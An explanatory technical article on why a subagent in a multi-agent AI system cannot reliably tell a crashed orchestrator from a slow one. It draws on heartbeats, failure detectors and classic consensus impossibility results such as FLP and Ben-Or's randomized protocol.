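# Failure detectors and the impossibility of telling a crashed orchestrator from a slow one

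## When a subagent stops hearing from its orchestrator

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model chooses a step, such as a web search, a database query or a file edit, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. In many systems, one agent, the orchestrator, launches others, called subagents, gives each of them part of the work and collects the results. A subagent may work for a long time while depending on an orchestrator that it cannot observe directly. If messages from the orchestrator stop, the orchestrator may have crashed, or it may only be slow.

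What the subagent should do next depends on whether the orchestrator has crashed or is only slow. If it has crashed, the subagent may be working for nobody while another agent starts the same job afresh, but if it is slow, the subagent has no reason to stop. This problem is much older than AI agents. Both the problem and the standard tool for it, the failure detector, come from distributed computing, the study of programs on separate machines that cooperate only by sending messages. In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, a draft proposal for how agents should report their state, Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) count the problem among the blind spots of current systems. They write that a crashed or hung agent "looks just like a slow one".

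### What passes between an orchestrator and a subagent

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an orchestrator can pass very little to a subagent. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the main agent writes a task message that summarises the job, and the subagent starts from that message without the earlier conversation. (A fork, a special kind of subagent, inherits the whole conversation.) Some project files load automatically. Otherwise, Anthropic tells developers, the prompt string in the launching call is the only content they pass from parent to subagent, so it must include any file path or earlier decision the subagent needs.

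While the subagent works, its launcher can send it further messages, including corrections, and the subagent treats these as normal task direction. When the subagent finishes, the launcher receives its final message but not its intermediate steps. By default the subagent runs in the background, so the launcher carries on with other things and reads the report in a later turn.

After launch, the orchestrator is better equipped to check on the subagent than the reverse. In Docker's agent software, the call that starts a background agent returns a task ID, which the parent can use to view or stop that agent, while the subagent receives only text. Some Claude Code subagents also have a tool for writing to the main agent, but having that tool does not tell them whether the main agent is running.

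Messages between an orchestrator and a subagent follow no regular schedule. A healthy orchestrator may send nothing between the task message and the final report, so silence is informative only if the designer has added a signal that the subagent expects to receive. The usual choice is a heartbeat, a short message that a process (a running program) sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. Gosmar and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in ordinary monitoring data, where a missing record may mean that nothing happened, that sampling dropped the record, or that the agent has died. Their proposal therefore requires every agent to declare its heartbeat interval in advance, between 1 and 300 seconds.

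### What can lie behind a silence

Suppose such a signal exists and then stops. The orchestrator could be in any of the following situations.

| Cause | What the orchestrator's process is doing | When signals can start again |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Nothing; it has stopped for good | Never |
| Long model call | Waiting for the model to finish its answer | When the answer arrives |
| Slow or hung tool | Waiting for a search, a query or another program | When the tool responds or a time limit ends the wait |
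| Rate limit | Waiting until the model provider accepts requests again | When the limit lifts |
| Suspended machine | Frozen in mid-step, with everything else on the machine | After the machine wakes |
| Cut network | Running normally, while its messages get lost or delayed | When the connection returns |
| Restart | Stopped for now, then loading its saved state | After recovery |

A separate program can keep sending heartbeats during a long model call. But if the orchestrator signals only between calls, the gaps can be very uneven. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, timed GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-R1 as they worked through the same problems in rounds. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the fastest model took 1.3 seconds per round and the slowest 15.2. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the figures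 were 5.8 and 370.6 seconds, with a median of 29.4. The slowest model also varied between rounds. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 came last in 50% of rounds, GPT-5-mini in 42% and Gemini in 8%. Newer models will give different numbers, but the spread matters because an orchestrator that is silent for six minutes may be working normally.

Tool calls can delay an orchestrator for just as long. According to Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code, calls to remote tools could hang and block the agent indefinitely until a fix was made. The software now aborts such a call after five minutes without a response, so an agent that has not crashed can still spend five minutes waiting. Gosmar and colleagues point out that a rate limit or an exhausted token budget can stop an agent from working while its process is healthy. They also allow for an agent that is properly waiting for a person to approve something.

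A suspended machine freezes everything on it, including any separate program that sends heartbeats. Waking the machine does not always get everything running again. Another entry in Anthropic's release notes is about background sessions that stopped silently in the middle of a turn after the machine slept and woke.

Restarts are awkward because the orchestrator may come back with a different state from the one it had before. OpenClaw is a platform that runs agents through a central process called the Gateway. Its documentation page *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* describes a registry that keeps each subagent's original task and its link to the parent through a restart, so that interrupted work can resume. *HearthNet* (2026) presents a design for running a smart home with several agents, in which a restarted agent first pulls the current state from a shared repository. If it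 then sends a command based on an older state, the root agent rejects the command and the restarted agent must synchronise again.

OpenClaw's documentation also describes a case that the table omits because nothing has gone wrong. A parent can complete its turn, yield or time out while its subagents are still working. It then goes silent because it has finished for now, but its subagents are not cancelled.

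### Crashes, suspicions and two kinds of error

In the theory, a crash means that a process stops for good and sends nothing more. Only the first row of the table meets this definition. An orchestrator that stops, reloads its saved state and resumes sending has not crashed; from the subagent's point of view, it was slow. Ruan and colleagues define failure more broadly, counting an agent as failed if it stops responding indefinitely, whether because of a server crash, a cut network or reasoning that never ends. This suits their protocol, which collects answers from a group of agents, since an answer that never arrives is equally useless whatever the reason. The definition is too coarse for a subagent, because an orchestrator behind a cut network is still running and can still act, and might even launch a replacement.

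The simplest way to detect a possible crash is to set a timeout, the length of silence after which the listener begins to suspect one. In a worked example by Gosmar and colleagues, an agent declares a heartbeat interval of 10 seconds, and its last message arrives at 17:01:39. The server that collects the heartbeats waits 2.5 intervals, or 25 seconds, and marks the agent "unreachable" at 17:02:04.

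A failure detector reports which processes it currently suspects of having crashed, and it may be wrong. A subagent's detector can be a few lines of ordinary code, with no language model involved, that compare the time since the last heartbeat with a timeout and add the orchestrator to a list of suspects or remove it. "Suspect" means only that the process is on this list. The entry is reversible, and under the proposed protocol the server must restore an unreachable agent's status as soon as the agent sends anything.

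A failure detector can make two kinds of mistake. It can suspect an orchestrator that is still running (a false suspicion), or fail to suspect one that has crashed (a missed crash). With a 25-second timeout, every crash is missed at first, and some can be missed for much longer. One fault listed in Claude Code's release notes kept background agents from ever starting again after a crash. The crashed program had left behind a lock file containing its process number, which the operating system had since given to another program. Presumably the software checked the number, found a live process and treated the old program as still running.

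### How long a message or a step can take

What a subagent can conclude from silence depends on whether delays have limits. In a synchronous system, message delivery and each step a process takes have known time limits, so a listener can add up the limits, wait that long and be certain that a silent process has crashed. In an asynchronous system, a message or a step may take any finite amount of time. In a partially synchronous system, limits exist, but either they are unknown or they hold only after some unknown moment.

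Systems of AI agents do not fit the synchronous description well. Steinder and Franke (2026) write in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that a critical property of the agent loop is that its length, cost and course are unknown in advance, since they depend on what the model chooses at each step. An engineer can impose a limit, for instance by aborting any tool call after five minutes, but that limit covers one kind of step and does not bound network delays or the time a machine spends suspended. Ruan and colleagues assume partial synchrony for the network that links their agents, meaning that after a finite but unknown period, every message arrives within a bounded delay. In a fully asynchronous system, the subagent can never be certain whether the orchestrator has crashed or is only slow, however long it waits, as the next section proves.

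### Who watches whom

Current agent frameworks deal mostly with silent subagents, which the orchestrator watches for. When a background subagent in Claude Code fails on an error from the model provider, the main agent receives a message with the name of the error and the subagent's last output. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gives each worker in a batch job a default limit of 1,800 seconds. In *HearthNet* the root agent marks a subordinate "manager" agent as unresponsive if its heartbeat is missing for two consecutive intervals (60 seconds by default). The root agent can then reissue the manager's unfinished tasks if another live manager has the right capability and can get fresh authorisation.

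This follows the conventions of older software. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, probes each program it runs and gets a yes or no on whether it is alive. In such designs, the watcher can both observe the programs below it and replace them.

Even downward watching is less common than one might expect. In *PANDA*, Laws and Nita-Rotaru (2026) made at least one agent crash during every task of a question-answering test. Three existing systems, Magentic-One, AgentNet and Internet of Agents, completed none of the tasks, while the paper's own system completed all of them. Internet of Agents cannot detect a crash before a subtask times out, and it took about 100 seconds on average to fail, compared with 8 for Magentic-One and 5 for AgentNet. The test was harsh, with a crash probability of one half at every step, and the designers were testing their own system.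 The results also do not separate orchestrator crashes from worker crashes. Still, they suggest that the three existing systems were not built to survive losing an agent.

*PANDA* comes closer than the rest to having subagents monitor their orchestrator. When one orchestrator directs several workers, it handles their failures, and the agent that first received the task, which Laws and Nita-Rotaru call the entrypoint, can monitor the orchestrator. The orchestrator can also save its plan to another agent so that work can resume after a crash. Every agent also periodically pings another, and if it gets no answer, it asks several others to try before declaring that agent dead. An agent that has received nothing for a set time pings some of its peers to ask whether they still consider it alive. This checks the agent's own status and gives it no definite information about the orchestrator.

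A subagent could also, in principle, subscribe to updates on its orchestrator through the proposed status protocol. The protocol's server passes every agent's state to authorised observers, some of which may be agents. The subagent would then depend instead on the server and the network between them.

A subagent watching its orchestrator is in a weaker position than the watchers in these frameworks. The orchestrator set the task and could have corrected it, and the subagent usually has no authority to appoint a successor. The subagent also has little information for interpreting the silence, because the task message will rarely include a warning that the orchestrator is about to begin a ten-minute model call. In a nested system, an agent in the middle may be watching for results from below while it waits for direction from above. Claude Code, for example, lets subagents launch their own subagents,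 by default up to three layers below the main conversation.

### A subagent with forty minutes of work

The following sections use one example. An orchestrator launches a subagent on another machine and gives it a 40-minute job, moving customer records from one database to another in batches. Because the machines are separate, the subagent cannot ask its own operating system whether the orchestrator's process still exists, and can learn about the orchestrator only over the network. Setups like this are already practical. For example, Anthropic lets Claude Code sessions send messages to sessions on another machine or in the cloud.

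The example has two variants, which differ in what produces the sign of life.

- In variant A, a separate small program runs beside the orchestrator and sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds. Over the whole job the subagent should receive about 240 of them.
- In variant B, the orchestrator itself signals, and only between its own model turns. A signal arrives every 20 seconds on average, so about 120 in all, but one long turn can stretch a single gap far beyond the average.

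Gosmar and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They recommend that an agent send heartbeats from its main work loop, as in variant B, because an independent thread can keep sending them while the main loop is blocked. Whether this advice suits a subagent that has to judge its orchestrator is a question to settle when choosing the signal. In both variants, the problem arises when the signals stop partway through the job, with some batches already in the new database, others still in the old one, and perhaps one in transit.

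## Why silence cannot prove a crash

Suppose the heartbeats in variant A stop arriving 18 minutes into the job, after the subagent has received 108 of them, one every 10 seconds. For simplicity, assume that the orchestrator and the small program that sends its heartbeats are one process, which runs or crashes as a whole. Assume also that the network never loses a message, although it may take any finite time to deliver one. Even under these conditions, which are easier than real ones, the subagent cannot tell whether the orchestrator has crashed.

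### Two runs that look the same

A run is one possible history of the whole system, consisting of every step of every process, every message, and the time each message arrives. In both of the following runs, the subagent has a 25-second timeout. In run 1, the orchestrator crashes right after sending heartbeat 108. In run 2, it keeps working and sends every heartbeat on time, but the network delays the two after 108 until 18:30.

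| Time | Orchestrator in run 1 | Orchestrator in run 2 | What reaches the subagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | Sends heartbeat 108, then crashes | Sends heartbeat 108 | Heartbeat 108 in both runs |
| 18:10 | Stopped | Sends heartbeat 109 | Nothing in either run |
| 18:20 | Stopped | Sends heartbeat 110 | Nothing in either run |
| 18:25 | Stopped | Running | Nothing in either run; the timeout expires |
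| 18:30 | Stopped | Running | Nothing in run 1; heartbeats 109 and 110 in run 2 |

By 18:25 the subagent has received the same task message and the same 108 heartbeats at the same times in both runs, followed by 25 seconds of silence. Its own steps so far are also the same, because nothing that differs between the runs has reached it. A deterministic rule, one that always gives the same output for the same input, must therefore give the same answer in both runs. That answer is wrong in run 2 if it is "crashed" and wrong in run 1 if it is "not crashed".

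A longer timeout does not solve the problem. With a ten-minute timeout, the subagent declares a crash at 28:00, but in some run the sixty heartbeats due since 18:00 all arrive at 28:05. Whatever timeout the designer picks, some run has a slightly longer delay. A rule that lengthens the timeout after each mistake fails in the same way, because the new timeout still depends only on what the subagent has received. The subagent can avoid a false declaration in every such run only by never declaring a crash, but then it waits forever in run 1.

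Sending the orchestrator a question doesn't help the subagent tell the two runs apart. In run 1 nobody answers, and in run 2 the network delays the orchestrator's answer along with its heartbeats. Asking other agents also fails if the network delays everything the orchestrator sends them. Peers can still help when the fault is on a single connection, which is why agents in *PANDA* consult several others before declaring one dead. How the subagent reasons doesn't matter either, since even a very capable language model would have the same messages from the orchestrator to reread in both runs.

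In variant B, run 2 does not even need a slow network, because the orchestrator may be in the middle of a long model turn and have sent nothing. In an aside on failures in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, Lamport (1978) noted that without physical time, nobody can distinguish a failed process from one that is pausing between events. He added that a user concludes that a system has crashed only because he has waited too long for a response.

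Run 2 is fairly realistic, since a network connection that drops and returns can deliver a backlog in one burst. The argument holds even if run 2 is unlikely, as long as nothing the subagent has received rules it out.

### What it means for a process to know something

In distributed computing, a process knows a fact if the fact is true in every run that looks the same to that process. In *Silence*, Goren and Moses (2018) say that two runs look the same to a process if it has the same local state in both, which covers its starting value, the current time, and everything it has done, sent and received. This definition of "knows" implies nothing about minds, and it applies equally to a thermostat and a language model.

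At 18:25 the subagent does not know whether the orchestrator has crashed, because runs 1 and 2 look the same to it, and the orchestrator has crashed in run 1 but is still running in run 2. The subagent knows something, in this sense, only if it is true in every run that looks the same to it. The actual run is always one of these, so knowledge can never be mistaken. This makes it much stronger than having good reason to believe something.

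The definition matters to anyone who writes a subagent's instructions. Goren and Moses use the principle that if a fact must be true whenever a process performs an action, the process must know the fact when it acts. They state it for deterministic protocols in a synchronous system, but the argument requires only determinism. If the fact were false in some run that looked the same to the process, the process would act in that run too, violating the requirement.

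In an asynchronous system, a subagent told to "start a replacement orchestrator only if the old one has crashed" can never act on that instruction without risking a breach, because it can never know that the old one has crashed. An instruction it can follow has to refer to what it has received, such as "if no heartbeat has arrived for 25 seconds". Its log should likewise record "no heartbeat since 18:00" rather than "orchestrator crashed at 18:00", because the crash is a guess.

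### The general results

Chandy and Misra (1985), in *How processes learn*, proved a general version for systems in which processes communicate only by messages. The conference paper sketches the application to crashes and refers to the 1986 journal version for the full treatment. They define knowledge for groups as well as single processes. A group knows a fact if the fact is true in every run in which each member has the same history as in the current run, so the group's knowledge includes whatever its members could work out by pooling what they have seen.

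The proof uses Chandy and Misra's result on how a group of processes learns about a process outside it. They call a fact local to a process if only that process's own steps can change it, so whether the orchestrator has crashed is local to the orchestrator. They show that a group cannot learn an outsider's local fact by sending messages or by computing. Some member has to receive a message from outside, and the fact must already have been true when the outsider sent it.

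Even as a group, the other processes could learn of the orchestrator's crash only if it sent them a message after crashing, and a crashed process sends nothing. They therefore remain, as Chandy and Misra put it, "unsure at all points about a process failure". "Unsure" here means that they know neither that the process has failed nor that it has not.

Sabel and Marzullo (1994), in *Simulating Fail-Stop in Asynchronous Distributed Systems*, asked instead what a failure detector can guarantee. They set two requirements:

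- If a process crashes, every other process eventually detects the crash, unless it crashes itself.
- No process ever detects a crash that has not happened.

They prove that no detector can meet both requirements in an asynchronous system where processes can crash. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A detector that suspects every process from the start meets the first, and one that never suspects any process meets the second. The result holds even though their model assumes that the network never loses or corrupts messages and delivers those on each channel in the order they were sent.

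Sabel and Marzullo prove the theorem indirectly. A detector that met both requirements could be used to solve consensus, the problem of getting all running processes to settle on one value, and an earlier proof had shown that consensus is impossible in such a system. The two runs give a shorter proof. To meet the first requirement, the subagent must declare a crash at some moment in run 1. If every delayed message in run 2 arrives after that moment, the subagent makes the same declaration there about an orchestrator that is still running, which breaks the second requirement.

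In Sabel and Marzullo's model, a detection is permanent even if it is mistaken. They get around the theorem by having the wrongly detected process crash itself, which makes the detection correct. Chandra and Toueg, whose work made detectors that can be wrong a standard tool, allow a detector to withdraw a suspicion. They attribute the impossibility results for asynchronous systems to the difficulty of determining whether a process has crashed or is only very slow.

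### What a message proves

Receiving a heartbeat is much better evidence than missing one. Chandy and Misra point out that any run in which a process receives a message must also contain the sending of that message, whereas a run can contain a sending without the receipt. So the subagent knows that the orchestrator sent heartbeat 108 and was running when it did, because this is true in every run that looks the same to the subagent. But the subagent does not know whether the orchestrator was still running one second later. In run 1, the orchestrator had already stopped by then.

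A message from the orchestrator can show that a suspected crash did not happen, but no length of silence can confirm the suspicion.

A message that arrives after the subagent suspects a crash does not always refute the suspicion, because the message may be old. Suppose the orchestrator sends heartbeat 109 at 18:10 and crashes at 18:15. The subagent correctly suspects a crash at 18:25, but the network delivers the heartbeat at 18:40. The heartbeat proves only that the orchestrator had not crashed by 18:10, so if the subagent drops its suspicion, it misses the crash. The status protocol of Gosmar and colleagues can make this mistake because it restores an unreachable agent as soon as any message arrives, although a further timeout corrects it.

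The subagent can get a firmer answer by sending a question after the suspicion begins, with a new number that the orchestrator must repeat in its reply. The orchestrator can send that reply only after receiving the question, so a reply with the new number means it was running after 18:25. Because a crash is permanent, the orchestrator had not crashed before then, and the suspicion was false when it arose. This reasoning needs no clock, only the order of events that Lamport defined in the same 1978 paper, in which a message is sent before it is received and the steps of a single process follow one another.

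If the orchestrator stays up, its reply eventually arrives, because every delay in this model is finite. If it has crashed, the reply never comes, but the subagent cannot tell this from a slow reply while it waits.

### The assumption that carries the argument

Run 2 is possible only because the system sets no limit on delay. Suppose instead that a running orchestrator always sends a heartbeat at least every 10 seconds, and that the network always delivers each one within 2 seconds. If heartbeat 108 reaches the subagent at 18:00, the orchestrator sent it by then, so a running orchestrator would send heartbeat 109 by 18:10, and it would arrive by 18:12. If nothing has arrived by then, the 12 seconds of silence prove to the subagent that the orchestrator has crashed.

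Goren and Moses study this kind of inference in systems with guaranteed delivery times. In one of their rules, a sender that may fail must send a message unless some condition holds. If the message does not arrive in time, the receiver can infer that the condition holds or a failure has occurred. When an orchestrator must send a heartbeat unconditionally, a missing heartbeat in such a system therefore means that a failure has occurred.

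Even with a firm limit on message delay, silence cannot prove a crash if the orchestrator also stops its heartbeats when it finishes a turn and waits for results, as a parent agent in OpenClaw goes quiet after its turn ends. The subagent can conclude only that the orchestrator has finished its turn or crashed. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) counts a missing message as a genuine null message only if the sender does send a message at that moment in some run. If the orchestrator was never due to send anything, its silence gives the subagent no information.

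The guarantee has to hold in every run, so a good record is not enough. Even if the slowest of a million past heartbeats took 1.8 seconds, the next could take half an hour because somebody closed a laptop. Chandy and Misra note that detection by timeout traditionally assumes certain execution speeds and maximum message delays. Without those assumptions, the subagent can still use a timeout, but its expiry does not prove a crash. If any delay on the path has no upper limit, run 2 becomes possible again, and in variant B the orchestrator's own turn has no time limit. Partial synchrony does not rule out run 2 either, because the subagent cannot know at any given moment that its wait has exceeded the limit or that the limit has begun to hold. A detector in such a system can still eventually stop making certain mistakes.

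The subagent cannot use its clock to determine whether the orchestrator has crashed. Lamport puts the error of a typical crystal-controlled clock at no more than about one part in a million, which is 2.4 milliseconds over the 40-minute job. But at the moment of decision, the clock shows 18:25 in both run 1 and run 2. It measures how long the subagent has waited and does not limit how long a message can take. Even perfectly synchronised clocks on both machines would not help, because the orchestrator's timestamps travel inside the messages that have not arrived.

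The argument also assumes that processes learn about each other only through messages. On a real machine, the operating system can detect directly that the orchestrator's process has ended and notify the subagent. This notice is positive evidence, and the proof does not rule it out because the operating system has access to something other than messages. If the whole machine loses power, however, no notice comes, and the subagent again has only silence to go on. The notice also shows only that one process has ended, which is not a crash if another program restarts the orchestrator from saved state.

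### What probability adds

A randomised rule does no better than a deterministic one. Let p be the probability that the rule has declared a crash by 18:25, given what the subagent has received. The subagent has received the same things in both runs, so p is the same in both. The rule has therefore wrongly declared a crash in run 2 with probability p and failed to declare the real crash in run 1 with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1 whatever the rule, so a designer can lower one only by raising the other. If the rule is to detect the crash in run 1 with 99% probability by some moment, there is a version of run 2 in which it declares a live orchestrator crashed with at least 99% probability by the same moment. The same holds for a subagent whose language model picks its words partly at random.

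Assigning probabilities to the runs themselves is much more useful. The asynchronous model shows only that run 2 is possible. A designer who also knows roughly how often orchestrators crash and how often live ones fall silent can estimate how strongly silence suggests a crash.

The chance that a silent orchestrator has crashed depends on how often orchestrators crash and how often live ones go silent. Suppose, with invented figures, that an orchestrator crashes in one out of every thousand periods of work. Over ten million periods, that gives 10,000 crashes, all followed by silence. If a live orchestrator is silent for 25 seconds in one out of every 10,000 of the remaining periods, there are another 999 silences without a crash, and a subagent that observes such a silence should put the chance of a crash at about 91%. If live orchestrators are silent for that long in one period out of every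 hundred, there are 99,900 silences without a crash, and the same observation implies only about a 9% chance of one.

The subagent cannot be certain that the orchestrator has crashed as long as a live one could produce the same silence. Waiting longer usually helps, because long silences from a live orchestrator are rarer than short ones, but some of them may never end. The model so far has assumed that every message eventually arrives. Suppose instead that the network permanently cuts off a running orchestrator in 5,000 of those ten million periods. However long the subagent waits, it cannot distinguish these cases from the 10,000 crashes, so its estimate of the chance of a crash can never rise above two in three.

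In their closing discussion, Chandy and Misra suggest adding time to their model, or replacing knowledge with belief, and warn that most of their results would not carry over to either case. A subagent on a real network has to work with belief rather than knowledge, and that belief is only as good as the rates it is based on. Estimates from those rates can be wrong because missing heartbeats are seldom independent. If one heartbeat in a hundred is late, two late in a row are a one-in-10,000 event only if the delays are independent. A single cut connection delays both, so the second missing heartbeat may add very little evidence of a crash beyond the first.

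## Why several subagents cannot be sure of agreeing that the orchestrator is gone

Suppose that in variant A the orchestrator splits the job among three subagents, P, Q and R, which run on separate machines and move different ranges of customer records. Subagents of the same orchestrator are called siblings. At 18:25 some or all of them have heard nothing from the orchestrator for 25 seconds. If P concludes that the orchestrator is gone and hands the unfinished work to a replacement, while Q and R keep working for the original, two sets of agents may write the same records. To prevent this, the siblings could vote by exchanging messages, settling on "gone" or "not gone", and all acting on the result.

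By comparing observations, the siblings can correct a mistake caused by a fault on one connection, but they cannot become certain that the orchestrator has crashed, because Chandy and Misra's result also applies to groups. A vote is meant only to give all three siblings the same answer, right or wrong. In an asynchronous system, they cannot guarantee even that if one of them may crash during the vote.

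### What a vote has to achieve

The siblings' vote is an instance of the consensus problem. Each process starts with a value, here its vote, and its decision is final. Aguilera and Toueg (2012), in *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm*, set out the usual three requirements, which for the siblings are:

- Agreement: no two siblings decide differently.
- Validity: if a sibling decides on an answer, at least one sibling voted for it. Without this, the siblings could agree by always deciding "not gone" whatever the votes.
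- Termination: every sibling that does not crash eventually decides.

If siblings never crashed, each could wait for all three votes and take the majority. But if one has crashed, the others would wait forever, so each sibling must be able to decide after seeing two votes, its own included. Suppose a split between those two votes counts as "not gone", P and Q vote "gone", and R votes "not gone". P and Q hear from each other first and decide "gone", while R hears from Q first, sees a split and decides "not gone". If a split counts as "gone" instead, the siblings can still disagree when P and Q vote "not gone" and R votes "gone".

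More rounds of messages make disagreement avoidable, but then the vote may never end.

### The theorem

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no protocol solves consensus under the following conditions:

- The processes are deterministic, so a process's state and the message it receives fix what it does next.
- The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once to any process that keeps running, but the delay can be any finite length and messages can arrive out of order.
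- At most one process stops, and it gives no warning.
- The processes have no synchronised clocks and no way of detecting a death.

The proof assumes less than the three requirements above, which makes the result stronger. Agreement is unchanged, but only one sibling has to decide, and instead of validity, the protocol only needs some runs to end in "gone" and others in "not gone". Any protocol that meets agreement and this weaker condition has at least one run in which no sibling ever decides, even though at most one sibling crashes and every message to a running sibling arrives.

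The difficulty arises because one of the voting subagents may crash. The orchestrator does not vote, and its crash is only the subject of the vote. The subagents would face the same difficulty if they were voting on which database table to move first.

Fischer and colleagues assume that processes cannot detect when another has died, and remark that nobody can then tell a stopped process from a very slow one. They use this inability, which the two-run argument proves, as a starting point for their theorem about agreement.

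### An open start

The proof follows the whole system from one configuration to the next. A configuration consists of every sibling's state and all undelivered messages. In one step, a single sibling receives a message (or finds none), changes its state and perhaps sends messages. A configuration is open ("bivalent" in the paper) if both outcomes are still possible from it, and settled ("univalent") if only one is. A configuration can be settled before any sibling has decided or can tell what the decision will be.

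The siblings must have at least one open starting configuration. Suppose instead that the votes alone always fixed the outcome, as in this table.

| Votes of P, Q and R | Only possible outcome |
|---|---|
| Gone, gone, gone | Gone |
| Gone, gone, not gone | Gone |
| Gone, not gone, not gone | Not gone |
| Not gone, not gone, not gone | Not gone |

Each row differs from the next in one sibling's vote, and the outcome must change between some pair of adjacent rows. Here it changes between the second and third rows, which differ only in Q's vote. But Q may crash before it sends anything, and P and R must still reach a decision if it does. They have the same votes in both rows and hear nothing from Q in either, so they can take the same steps and decide the same way. In one of the two rows, they can therefore reach an outcome that the table excludes. The same reasoning applies wherever the outcome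 changes.

### Keeping the vote open

Next, take any open configuration and any message waiting for P. The network can always deliver this message, perhaps after some other steps, and leave the configuration open. To see why, suppose that delivering the message always settled the outcome, whatever steps came before it. Since both outcomes are possible at the start, delivery would settle on "gone" at some points and "not gone" at others. Two such points with opposite outcomes must then be a single step apart. Say that delivery settles on "not gone" before the step and "gone" after it.

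If Q or R takes that step, the order makes no difference, because steps by different siblings do not interfere. Suppose P receives the message first, which settles the outcome as "not gone", and then Q takes its step. The system reaches the same configuration as it would have if Q had gone first, and that configuration was supposed to be settled as "gone". The outcome cannot be settled both ways, so this case is impossible.

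The other possibility is that P itself takes the step. P may have crashed just before taking it, so Q and R must be able to decide without P. Suppose they do, and P then turns out to have been slow. If P receives the message straight away, the outcome must be "not gone". If P takes the other step first and then receives the message, the outcome must be "gone". But Q and R have already made a final decision, which conflicts with one of these outcomes. This case is impossible too, so delivering the message must sometimes leave the vote open.

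The endless run starts from an open configuration, with the siblings in a queue. After whatever other steps are needed to keep the vote open, the sibling at the front receives its oldest waiting message and goes to the back of the queue. Repeating this gives every sibling infinitely many turns and delivers every message, yet nobody ever decides.

No sibling crashes in this run. The University of Rochester lecture slides *The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus* point out that the proof uses the possibility of a single failure twice, once for the open start and once for the case in which P takes both steps. Because the siblings are prepared to go on without a crashed sibling, a run can continue forever even if none of them crashes.

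A small protocol with two stages per round shows how this can happen. In the first stage, each of the three siblings sends its vote to the others and waits until it has two votes, including its own. If they match, it proposes that answer. Otherwise, it reports that it has no proposal. In the second stage, it waits for two of these messages, including its own. It decides on an answer if both messages propose it, adopts the answer as its new vote if only one does, and keeps its old vote if neither proposes an answer. Two siblings can never propose opposite answers in the same round, because each proposal needs two of the three votes.

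Suppose P and R vote "gone" and Q votes "not gone". P and R each count their own vote and Q's, while Q counts its own and P's. All three see a split, propose nothing and keep their votes. The remaining votes arrive in the next round, too late to count. If the delays fall the same way in every round, the siblings vote forever.

### What the theorem leaves open

That run needs the same unlucky delays each time. As soon as P and R hear from each other before they hear from Q, both propose "gone". Every sibling then sees at least one proposal, and all of them decide by the end of the next round. The theorem permits a protocol like this, in which siblings never decide differently and runs usually finish. It rules out only a guarantee that every run finishes.

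Fischer and colleagues conclude that such problems may still have practical solutions, but that the result shows a need for more realistic assumptions about timing or for less strict requirements. They also apply the result to commit protocols, which databases use to agree on whether to keep or discard a change. Like the siblings' vote, every such protocol in an asynchronous system has a "window of vulnerability", a period in which one slow or unreachable process can hold up all the others indefinitely.

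Siblings cannot be sure of agreeing because one of them might crash during the vote. Fischer and colleagues give a protocol that always finishes if more than half the processes are alive at the start and none dies afterwards, even though nobody knows in advance which ones are dead. With three siblings, each announces itself and waits to hear from one other. It then sends everyone its vote and the name of the sibling it heard from, and waits for the same information from that sibling and from any others it learns about through these messages. Waiting is safe because a sibling that has sent a message was alive at the start and, by assumption, will not crash later. If P and Q hear from each other and R hears from P, all three can work out that P and Q form the core group, and they apply a fixed rule to those two votes. Real siblings can crash at any time, so they cannot rely on this protocol,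 but it shows that missing voters alone do not prevent agreement.

### Tossing coins

Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, found a way round the theorem soon after its first announcement. His protocol changes the two-stage vote above so that a sibling that sees no proposal tosses a coin for its next vote instead of keeping the old one. If all three siblings toss, their coins match with probability 1/4, and they then decide in the next round. Even if the delays keep producing splits, the chance that the coins have not matched after ten such rounds is about 6%.

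The endless runs still exist, but together they have probability zero. *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* (Aspnes, 2003) explains why they cannot be eliminated. If a protocol with coin tosses finished in every run, replacing each toss with a fixed result would produce a deterministic protocol that always finishes, which contradicts the theorem. Agreement and validity must still hold in every run, so chance affects only how long the vote takes.

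A bad pattern of delays need not split the vote every time. Aguilera and Toueg assume a "strong adversary", an imaginary scheduler that sees every process's state and every message, and times deliveries to do the most harm. They show that in every two rounds, whatever the scheduler does, some sequence of coin results makes all the votes agree. With n processes, that sequence has a probability of at least 1 in 2 to the power 2n, or 1 in 64 for three siblings. Since the siblings can try again indefinitely, they eventually succeed with probability 1. Ben-Or warned that the expected number of rounds may grow exponentially with the size of the group, though this hardly matters for three siblings.

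Aguilera and Toueg prove that using one shared coin, so that the tosses always match, can keep the protocol from ever finishing instead of speeding it up. If the possible crashes amount to at least a third of the group but less than half, the strong adversary can do this with probability at least one half. Three siblings with one possible crash fall in that range. Aspnes observes that nature is probably not as malicious as such an adversary, so an ordinary network is unlikely to cause this, but the proof of the original protocol does not cover the shared-coin version.

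Ben-Or's protocol uses coin flips, but it still works only if more than half the processes keep running, and he notes that no protocol can avoid this condition. For two siblings to tolerate one crash, each must be able to decide alone. If the network separates them for long enough, each will decide alone, and they may decide differently. Three siblings can tolerate one crash and five can tolerate two.

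A protocol can also rely on random timing in the network. In *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus*, Aspnes describes models in which message deliveries or other events are randomly timed. These models allow very simple protocols, but their assumptions may not hold in practice. *Byzantine Consensus in the Random Asynchronous Model* (2025) proves that, in a recent model of this kind, a protocol tolerating crashes of just under half the processes finishes with probability 1.

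### Relying on time

Limits on delay also make consensus possible. Aspnes describes protocols that work even in partially synchronous systems. If up to f processes may crash and messages are known to take at most d seconds, no protocol can guarantee a decision in less than (f + 1) × d seconds. For example, if one sibling may crash and messages take up to two seconds, no protocol can guarantee a decision in less than four seconds.

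Failure detectors are another way to reach consensus. In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, Chandra and Toueg solve consensus with detectors that make infinitely many mistakes, provided the mistakes are of the right kind. The next section explains which kinds are allowed.

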